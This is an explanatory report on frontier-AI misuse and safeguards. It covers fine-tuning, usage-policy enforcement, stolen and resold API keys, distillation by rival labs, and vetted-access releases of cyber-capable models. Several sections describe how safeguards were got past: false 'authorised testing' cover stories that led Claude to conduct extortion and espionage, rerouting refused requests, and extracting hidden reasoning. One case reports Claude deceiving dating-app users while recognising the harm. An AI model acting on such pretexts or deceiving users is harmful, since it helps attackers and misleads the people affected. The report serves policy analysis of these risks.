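John Schulman, a co-author of the study, works at Thinking Machines Lab, a company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Its first product, Tinker, is a fine-tuning service for open-weight models. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker* reports that, at launch, customers on a waiting list could train models from Meta and Alibaba, including one with 235 billion weights, while Thinking Machines managed the hardware. Tinker trains a small add-on instead of changing the whole model, which keeps costs low by letting many customers share the same machines.

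Tinker's customers can download what they have trained and run it elsewhere, which OpenAI's customers can't do.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids people to use the company's model weights, or remove safety measures, for weapons that could cause mass casualties, attacks on critical infrastructure or malicious code. The company is well placed to enforce this while a job runs on its own machines, since it has the customer's account and can inspect the data. Once a customer has downloaded the weights, the company would have to hear about a violation from somebody else, and could then only close the account or sue.

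Stricter rules at Tinker would not stop a capable attacker from fine-tuning the same models, because the original weights are public and anyone can rent hardware. The service mainly helps people who couldn't manage the training themselves. The models' developers also can't count on defences meant to preserve refusals through such training. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six such defences on four open-weight models, and in all 72 training runs the model ended up more harmful than it had started.

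### Whether criminals use fine-tuning services

Almost all the evidence that people can misuse closed models' fine-tuning services comes from researchers. Their experiments show what an attacker could do but give little idea of how many criminals have tried.

Criminals have good reasons to prefer other methods to fine-tuning closed models. Jailbreak prompts don't require a training file, and people can tune open-weight models without a provider's permission. The models that OpenAI and Microsoft let customers tune are also much less capable than the ones anyone can prompt. These reasons were weaker in 2023 and 2024, when open-weight models were less capable and Qi's cheap fine-tuning attack still worked.

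A lack of known cases of misuse would be weak evidence that the services were safe, because a provider learns only of the attacks it detects. All eight of Egler's attacks passed OpenAI's checks, and a criminal who had used one of them might have left no public trace. Providers could look for such cases by auditing the tuned models still running, but at a 1% false-alarm rate, an audit would flag about 1,000 of every 100,000 harmless models.

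## Usage policies, account checks and recorded misuse

The evidence that criminals misuse closed models is much stronger for ordinary requests than for fine-tuning. Anthropic has published detailed cases of extortionists, spies and fraudsters who used Claude in ways the company's rules prohibited. The rules were usually clear, but it was hard to identify the people breaking them and keep them out.

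### How a written rule becomes a barrier

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, last updated in November 2026, applies to everyone who uses Claude, including through a cloud company or another firm's product. Among other things, it forbids writing malware, breaking into systems without the owner's permission, and making a pathogen deadlier or easier to spread.

A rule like this stops nobody until Anthropic notices a violation, connects it to an account and acts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists the ways the company learns of misuse: detection tools, its own enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. Investigators then review the activity and try to work out who is behind it. The company may warn the user, slow or limit their access, suspend them or close the account. A block by a classifier doesn't in itself count as a violation, which is sensible because the classifiers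 block many harmless requests.

Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The most dangerous users stood out for how they organised the AI's work, not for their technical skill. A provider that watches mainly for expert hackers would therefore miss some of the worst cases.

Some rules have exceptions that Anthropic can't easily check, such as the one for attacks that a system's owner has authorised. Other rules prohibit opening another account after a ban, reselling Claude without authorisation, and using it from a country Anthropic doesn't serve. These access rules are often easier to enforce because Anthropic doesn't have to establish what the user intended. In May 2026 it banned two researchers because they were in unsupported regions. They were working on toxins in state-supported programmes. Their work had plausible medical uses,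 and the biology classifier had let most of it through by design.

Police can act against a person who misuses a model, while a ban only removes that person's access to one tool. Under the policy, Anthropic commits to reporting child sexual abuse material to the authorities, as well as cases where a child may be at imminent risk of sexual abuse. It makes no such commitment for hacking or biological weapons, though it says it has shared information about such cases with authorities where appropriate.

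### Checking who the user is

Bans work better when the provider knows whom it has banned. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, explains that Anthropic can require proof of identity when its systems detect signs of abuse, including unauthorised resale and use from countries such as China, Russia and Iran. Users who fail the check lose their accounts. Anthropic also tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation so that it can act against them together.

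Criminals already know how to defeat identity checks on other services. One Russian-speaking criminal automated account opening on exchanges and marketplaces, including the identity check. The same criminal also lured people to fake verification pages that sent their details to the real site, then took over the verified sessions. Anthropic doesn't report anyone using these methods against its own checks, but the methods would probably work on many sites.

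An identity check also does nothing about an honest customer's account that somebody else is using.

### Thirty days of records

A provider can spot misuse spread over many conversations only if it keeps them. Many business customers had contracts for zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store their requests and answers. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it ended that option for the new model. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that the company keeps requests and answers for at least 30 days on every platform, then deletes them unless it needs them for a safety investigation or must keep them by law. A customer with a zero-retention contract could turn on storage for one part of its account, according to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a workspace*, but had to accept that Anthropic might look at the data for safety and security.

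Many companies found the data retention requirement unacceptable. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, law firms and healthcare providers said they couldn't use the model without breaking privacy rules, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of it. Anthropic consulted more than 100 business customers and changed its policy in September. It let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with zero retention until a new system was ready, and planned to introduce that system in phases from that autumn. The new system keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls, and the customer decides who reviews flagged activity. A month before Anthropic's change, OpenAI had announced its own system for monitoring without keeping customers' data.

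The change is good for privacy but probably makes some misuse harder to catch. Anthropic had introduced the 30-day rule partly because criminals were using business customers' stolen credentials, and it found this difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. For now, someone who steals a zero-retention customer's credentials gets the same privacy protections as the customer. Classifiers can still check each exchange as it happens, but investigators can't go back and compare sessions. Under the new system, detecting this kind of misuse will depend heavily on whether the customer's own reviewers recognise activity that didn't come from their organisation.

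### Attackers who lied about their purpose

In 2025 a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in an extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude looked for ways into their networks, helped steal passwords, selected which data to take and wrote the ransom notes. It also analysed the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin.

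Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) shows that the criminal disguised the work with a cover story about testing networks under official support contracts. The story was in a file of standing instructions that Claude Code read as background to every request. Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a classifier for this kind of activity and gave technical details to partners. The report doesn't say what first alerted Anthropic.

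A Chinese state-sponsored group told much the same lie in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed that November. The group posed as a security firm doing defensive tests, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation on its own.

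In both cases the attackers exploited the exception for authorised testing. A provider could prevent this only by refusing to help real testers or by checking in advance that testers are authorised, as approval programmes are meant to do.

By 2026, Anthropic was finding similar automation in much smaller operations. One group, which included two undergraduates at a Chinese university, targeted roughly fifty organisations. Its agents searched around the clock for unknown flaws in security products and network devices, and one search produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the group, but says little about how the group got this work past Claude's safeguards.

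### Misuse made of ordinary requests

Some misusers did not need to disguise individual requests. In 2025 Anthropic found North Korean operatives using Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false pretences, to earn money for the regime. Front-end development (building the visible part of websites and apps) made up 61% of their activity and other programming another 26%, and an honest programmer would ask for the same help. Anthropic found the first accounts through public reporting and more with information from partners.

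A dating-app fraud in April 2026 was just as hard to detect from a single conversation. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks, Claude played over 4,700 invented people and exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary companion app and didn't mention the deception or the charges for messages. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled, even in a few where it had identified the harm in its reasoning. The studio was plainly breaking the policy, which forbids convincing people that they are talking to a human, but this would have been hard to prove from one conversation.

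Anthropic describes the same difficulty with a buyer procuring goods for Russian government and defence customers. Claude helped compare prices, find suppliers and process tender documents, all routine office work. The buyer's briefings described the plan to evade European export controls, so investigators could see the purpose once they read the requests together.

Biology has the hardest cases because even the whole project may be ambiguous. Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour for research on poxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The scientists wanted to find genes that help the viruses evade the immune system and show that removing one weakens a virus. The classifiers allowed the work. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm, but it acknowledges that the results would be equally useful to someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen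 the trait. Anthropic couldn't have judged the scientists by the account's history either, because the account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

### What misusers did when the safeguards held

In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with another grant application. The project aimed to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute.

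Investigators traced the blocked request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in countries Anthropic doesn't serve access to AI models. The platform sent their traffic through American servers to hide their location, and used a zero-retention service to hide what they asked. When it expected Claude to refuse a request, it sent the request to a competitor's model.

Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator returned within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. Its customers still reached Claude through partners that kept no data. The operator also added a routing test that failed if a sensitive biology request reached Claude instead of a more permissive model.

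The classifier blocked all the exchanges connected with the original request. But the scientists could still get help from a model with weaker safeguards, and the virus research continued.

Classifiers had a clearer benefit in a case involving bird flu. A researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how the virus adapts to mammals. The researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, because its newer ones blocked such work. Anthropic judges that they gave mostly clerical help, well short of what a stronger model could have offered. For this person, the safeguards delayed access to the stronger model's abilities but didn't stop the project.

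A refusal can also change only part of an operation. A Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic used Claude to write slanted news for a local radio station every day. The user also asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, so the user attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. Anthropic learned of the operation from outside investigators who had been studying the station.

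### Stolen and resold access

A customer's software identifies itself to an API with a key, a long string of characters that works like a password. A criminal who steals a key can sell it or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, and the provider's records will then list the owner as the user.

People linked to ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took AI keys from companies they had broken into. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. In spring 2026, a lone French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The activist found keys that customers had accidentally left in publicly available software, then switched between them so that the attacks blended in with the owners' normal traffic. The campaign had 42 targets, mostly political parties, media and related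 organisations in Europe, and the activist broke into at least 14 of them.

Anthropic stresses that the thieves took these keys from its customers and didn't break into its own systems. That is reassuring about the security of the weights, but the problem is harder to fix because the provider has to rely on thousands of customers to protect their keys.

Resellers collect stolen keys and login sessions, open accounts under false names and sell cheap access to anyone, including people in countries where Claude isn't available. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised discounted access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole customers' Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers.

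The Russian-speaking criminal who automated identity checks also tried to gain access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released. The criminal tricked an AI vendor's testing system into revealing its keys, then used similar methods to attack about thirty AI companies in four days. Every attempt to reach the model failed, but outside partners and testers are an obvious target whenever a company gives them a model early.

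In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said the attackers were using automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as quoted by Johnson (2026) in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Neither Johnson nor Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports how many attackers used each. The split matters for policy because providers can try to cut off resellers, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model.

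The NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting only known weaknesses and that their tools gave them no new capability, though AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen. For attacks of this kind, the protective lag has already ended, and keeping the newest models away from criminals would do little to stop them.

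Criminals can also manage with old models. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference that many of the groups it tracks use models such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards are easy to overcome. If a model refuses a request, the attacker can start a new session and try again. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave an AI agent only basic instructions, and the agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

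### What provider reports can't show

A provider can report only the misuse it has caught, so attackers who hide well are less likely to appear in Anthropic's 2026 report. Anthropic also chooses which cases to publish, and says those in the report are its most notable and novel, not typical ones. The cases show what some misusers did, but not how common misuse is or what share of it Anthropic finds.

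Anthropic found only one case of the reported misuse on Fable or Mythos models, an attempt to copy a model's abilities. The safeguards may explain much of this, since they are why the bird flu researcher ended up on weaker models. But Fable 5 came out only in June, more than halfway through the period the report covers, and was then offline for almost three weeks. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its newest safeguards work.

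Each company also sees only its own part of an operation. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies. Anthropic shared what it found with those companies, but someone who divides the work more carefully may look harmless to every company involved.

Even when a provider catches someone, the ban may not last. If it takes *D* days on average to detect a misuser and the misuser takes *R* days to return, then:

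share of time with access = *D* ÷ (*D* + *R*)

If detection takes 21 days, about as long as the ShinyHunters affiliates used their stolen key, and a misuser needs three days to return, the misuser has access 21/24 of the time, or about 88%. Detecting the misuser twice as fast lowers that share only to 78%, while making the return take three weeks lowers it to 50%. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that when misusers can return within days, making it harder to return does more good than catching them somewhat sooner.

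The formula also assumes that a banned user stops working until they get back in. Many will use another company's model or an open-weight one in the meantime, so they lose only the difference in ability between the two models.

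## Training rival models on a closed model's answers

A company that loses its accounts still has the answers it collected, and it can train its own model on them. This is called distillation, in which a weaker "student" model learns from the answers of a stronger "teacher". AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. But if somebody distils another company's closed model and publishes the student's weights, anyone can download a model with some of the closed model's abilities.

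### From questions to a new model

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude to Chinese companies, so developers there who want to train on its answers mostly get access through resold accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests.

The developer then asks the teacher a huge number of questions about the skills it wants the student to learn, such as programming. It throws out the bad answers and trains the student on the rest, as in a fine-tuning job. But this training runs on the developer's own machines, so the teacher's provider never gets a training file to screen.

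Training a rival on a closed model's answers can start with a small project. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and made 10,750 training examples for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Reuters described the case in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

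A teacher model can also grade a student model's answers, and the student then learns from the scores by trial and error. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude this way. Some developers get a model's answers without asking the questions themselves. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

### The accusations and the replies

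In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it told two US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had made more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. That averages only about 26 exchanges per account per day. Accounts in use at any one time must have been busier, since banned ones drop out, but the low average suggests why a provider has to look for patterns across accounts.

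Anthropic published much larger numbers in September and named seven companies.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
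| Z.ai | Not accused | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No figure | |

Alibaba's September figure overlaps with the one in the June letter, so adding the two would double-count. The counts are also a poor measure of how much a student model learned. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. SenseTime's purchases would be counted under other people's accounts.

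Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept the exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. Some contained passwords and company secrets that the customers thought they were giving to a Chinese model.

The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations in a September advisory. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, and described distillation as "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is not a claim that the government directed them.

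None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, though a Chinese embassy spokesman called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Alibaba did not immediately answer questions about the June letter. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, defended distillation as a widely used technique and accused Anthropic of trying to hold China back. Anthropic added SenseTime to its list about three months later.

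Tian is right that the technique is common, and it isn't illegal in itself. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms restrict using their models' answers to build competitors. But in Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), a Chinese compliance specialist says that neither Chinese nor American law defines distillation clearly enough to act on, and that this is why American companies lobbied instead of suing. The false identities and stolen payment cards that Anthropic describes are much harder to defend than the training method.

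Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment details and other records that only it and its partners hold. It also supports export controls on chips and competes with the companies it accused. The government advisory makes the basic accusation more credible, but the agencies may have relied partly on the same records.

### How the answers end up in open weights

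Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all published the weights of major models. A developer can start collecting a closed model's answers as soon as the public can use it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours. The launch of a closed model can therefore make open weights of similar strength appear sooner.

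The student doesn't inherit the teacher's classifiers or account checks, and it refuses dangerous requests only if its developer trains it to.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the model that later turned Firefox fixes into working attacks, is the clearest example. Before its release, Z.ai's researchers built hacking challenges from public lists of flaws and tried to collect Claude Fable 5's solutions. Anthropic says Fable 5's cyber safeguards disrupted so many attempts that the researchers gave up on Fable 5. They switched to another American company's best model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers, because they thought both had weaker safeguards. Nobody has shown how much of GLM-5.3's hacking ability came from this campaign, and Z.ai's own training may account for most of it.

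### What a student can learn from harmless answers

Blocking dangerous answers doesn't fully solve the problem, because a student can improve at dangerous tasks by learning from harmless ones. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, tested this with an open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, in a version that no longer refused requests. They trained it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each harmless by itself, and scored it on eight tasks about chemical weapons. They then calculated how much of the gap to an unrestricted Claude 3.5 Sonnet it had closed:

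share of gap recovered = (trained open model − original open model) ÷ (unrestricted frontier model − original open model)

For example, if the original open model scored 2 and the frontier model 4, a trained model that scored 2.8 would have recovered 40% of the gap. Llama recovered 38.8% on average. Training on chemistry textbooks or on the open model's own answers produced little or no gain, so the improvement evidently came from the frontier model's answers.

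The safeguards did help. In a separate comparison, training Llama on harmful answers recovered 50.9% of its gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while training it on harmless ones recovered 33.7%, about a third less. But training it on harmless answers from a better model, the newer Claude 4 Opus, recovered 71.1% of the same gap.

These percentages measure the quality of written instructions, which nobody tried in a laboratory. An AI model scored each answer by comparing it with reference answers. Its judgments matched those of human experts 88% of the time, but it lowered the score for only about half of the mistakes the researchers had planted. In chemistry, one wrong solvent or temperature can ruin a procedure, so a student that recovers 40% of the gap may still be useless to a novice. The 71% figure also measures how close Llama came to an older model, not to the teacher.

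Anthropic similarly reports from its own research that a model distilled from a frontier model can help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about either subject, because general reasoning carries over. A classifier that judges each answer separately can't prevent this, for much the same reason that it can't catch fine-tuning files made up of harmless examples.

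### How much distillation shortens the lag

The lag averaged four months in early 2026 by Epoch AI's main measure. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up as far as they had. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

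Copying probably saves a lot of effort. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, many of the most important innovations came from the organisations with the most computing power, so a company with less has to rely more on what others have already worked out. But a model trained on another's answers still has to be large and well trained to make use of them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, and it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. Moonshot's choice of benchmarks may have favoured it, but a model that had only imitated Opus would be unlikely to do so well.

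How a company divides its computing power between experiments and final training runs could also show how much it depends on copying. A company that can learn from the leaders should need fewer experiments, leaving more computing power for the final run. Epoch AI compared the two uses and found that MiniMax fitted this pattern somewhat but Z.ai didn't. At both companies, final training runs used less than half of the research computing. Epoch calls the evidence inconclusive because the comparison includes so few companies.

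Some writers think the effect is overrated. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, describes answers from frontier models as a very efficient way to get a new model started on reasoning, but doubts that losing access to them would hold Chinese companies back much. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent companies more than large technology firms, which have plenty of their own data. Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today* that developers can also learn from the best open-weight models, which are now strong enough for this and which nobody can ban them from using.

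The crackdown in late 2026 was the first test of these predictions. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's flagship had also stalled.

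It will be hard to tell how much of any further delay comes from the safeguards, because a US rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres took effect on November 19. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, an estimate that concerns chips alone. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that chip limits and the distillation crackdown together could lead to a gap of up to nine months.

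Distillation probably shortens the lag most for particular skills, such as step-by-step reasoning and long programming tasks, and the accused companies mainly collected answers that demonstrate these skills. The evidence is consistent with a saving of a few weeks, a couple of months, or more. No published measurement supports the claim that distillation is the main reason for China's progress.

### Countermeasures and their cost to honest users

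Providers look for large numbers of similar requests aimed at one skill and for accounts that share payment methods or timing. Anthropic also has classifiers that recognise attempts to collect training data, and it strengthened them when it launched Fable 5. An honest company running the same request over thousands of documents can look similar, so providers will likely block some such customers by mistake.

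Another defence is to hide the model's full reasoning, which is especially valuable for training because it shows a student model how to reach an answer. Anthropic now encrypts Claude's full reasoning and gives users a summary. With Fable 5.1, new API accounts also can't change the earlier parts of a conversation that contains reasoning. These measures make it harder for developers to find out why the model made a mistake, and give programmers less freedom to edit long conversations for ordinary reasons.

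Hidden reasoning can still leak. One company sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different method of extracting the reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the company then ran a larger campaign using the few methods that had worked.

The three US agencies also suggested that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. This could be effective, since a developer might train on thousands of spoiled answers before noticing. But The Next Web objects that ordinary customers mistaken for distillers would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. The agencies would have providers inform legitimate researchers, which helps only if providers can identify them. Anthropic had already dropped its own hidden changes to Fable 5's answers after users objected.

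Identity checks burden everyone who has to pass one, and determined resellers can get around them. Lawfare reports that resellers forge identity documents for Chinese users and, if that fails, recruit people in low-income countries to pass the checks in person. The resellers' customers include students, professors and programmers as well as AI companies, so the resellers would stay in business even if every company stopped distilling. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described the underlying problem as a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to access.

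Z.ai's switch from Fable 5 to less protected models also shows the limits of what one provider can achieve. A company that protects its model well may keep that model's particular strengths out of the next open-weight release, but the developer of that release can still train on answers from a competitor's model that is nearly as good. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it doesn't offer to the general public.

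## Releasing to vetted users first

Anthropic gives Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 only to users it has approved, so that defenders can use the models' hacking ability before attackers get similar capabilities. This practice is called vetted access. In its fullest form, a company first gives a model with fewer safeguards to selected organisations whose software many people depend on. Those organisations fix the weaknesses the model finds, and the company then releases a version with more safeguards to everyone. In 2026, the wait between the two releases ranged from zero to nine weeks.

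### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to make it generally available. The model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners for the first stage, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered all of them up to $100 million of free use. In the meantime, it planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model.

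On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. The company estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

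A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and let the Glasswing partners move to Mythos 5. It has since updated both models in parallel, releasing version 5.1 of each in September and 5.2 in November. According to Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, individuals as well as organisations can apply for Mythos 5.1. In October Anthropic launched a larger verification programme with three levels of access and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. Approved users at first had only a temporary head start over ordinary users, but the difference in access is now lasting.

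### OpenAI's levels of access

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in late April with its usual safeguards, and relaxed them for cybersecurity defenders it had vetted. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the three levels of access with a publicly known flaw. The ordinary model declines to write exploit code for it. The trusted-access version writes the code, so that a defender can check whether a repair works, but refuses to run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI began offering to defenders of critical infrastructure on May 7, writes the code and runs it against a live system.

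GPT-5.5-Cyber is hardly more capable than GPT-5.5, because OpenAI mainly trained it to refuse less. Its users face stronger identity checks and closer monitoring, and from June 1 individual members using the most permissive models had to protect their accounts against phishing. These measures help OpenAI identify users but are less useful for establishing whether a user has permission to attack a particular system. OpenAI acknowledges that it needs to be more certain of that permission before it can widen access.

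### The GPT-5.6 preview

On June 26, two weeks after a US government directive forced Fable 5 offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies that the government had approved. Officials had been seeing previews of the model for a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). CAISI then tested it further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI made the model generally available on July 9.

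The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI needed permission. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a source says the administration had given OpenAI the green light, but a White House official says "no such permission is required or granted". OpenAI said it was limiting the preview at the government's request and, according to Fortune (2026), described the arrangement as voluntary. It may have been voluntary legally, but the request would have been hard to refuse because OpenAI had just seen the same administration take a competitor's model off the market.

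### How long each head start lasted

The table counts the days between a restricted release and the public release of a guarded model of similar strength.

| Restricted release | Date | Public release | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first partners | April 7 | Fable 5, June 9 | 63 days |
| Mythos Preview, 150 added partners | June 2 at the earliest | Fable 5, June 9 | 7 days at most |
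| GPT-5.5-Cyber | May 7 | GPT-5.5, about two weeks earlier | None |
| Mythos 5 | June 9 | Fable 5, June 9 | None |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26 | GPT-5.6, July 9 | 13 days |

Some Glasswing partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, so their head start was longer than 63 days. The power and water companies that joined in June had almost no head start by this count.

The length of the partners' advantage depends less on release dates than on what attackers could do with the public models. If Fable 5's safeguards have held, the advantage continued after June 9. An attacker who couldn't get past any closed model's safeguards probably had to wait for the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, about seven months after Glasswing began.

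Defenders' head start over skilled attackers may have been only about two weeks. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) describes testing in which GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. Anthropic could withhold its own model, but it couldn't control when a competitor would release one almost as strong.

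### What defenders repaired

Glasswing's partners found flaws much faster than they had before. An update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on May 22, reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its main systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. The update gives no total for the flaws that partners repaired.

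Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, were much slower. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outside security firms, or occasionally Anthropic's own staff, then checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated serious. About 91% were real flaws, and 62% were both real and serious. By May 22, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

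Anthropic also keeps a public count that includes less serious flaws. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| Open-source flaws | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

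The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number waiting for a patch tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. Maintainers probably patched somewhat more than that, since they sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, but a patch protects only the people who install it. Many of the newer reports were also still within the usual 90 days for a repair.

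Maintainers take an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. By convention, the finder then waits about 45 more days before publishing the details, so that users can update. This takes about 59 days in total, and Fable 5 came 63 days after Glasswing began. That left just enough time for a flaw that Anthropic reported on the first day, but not for one it reported a week later. The GPT-5.6 preview lasted less than the two weeks that an average patch takes.

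Much of the delay comes before a maintainer hears about the flaw. By November, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, of which the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported only 1,862 findings to maintainers after this review and another 3,225 without it. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write patches fast enough.

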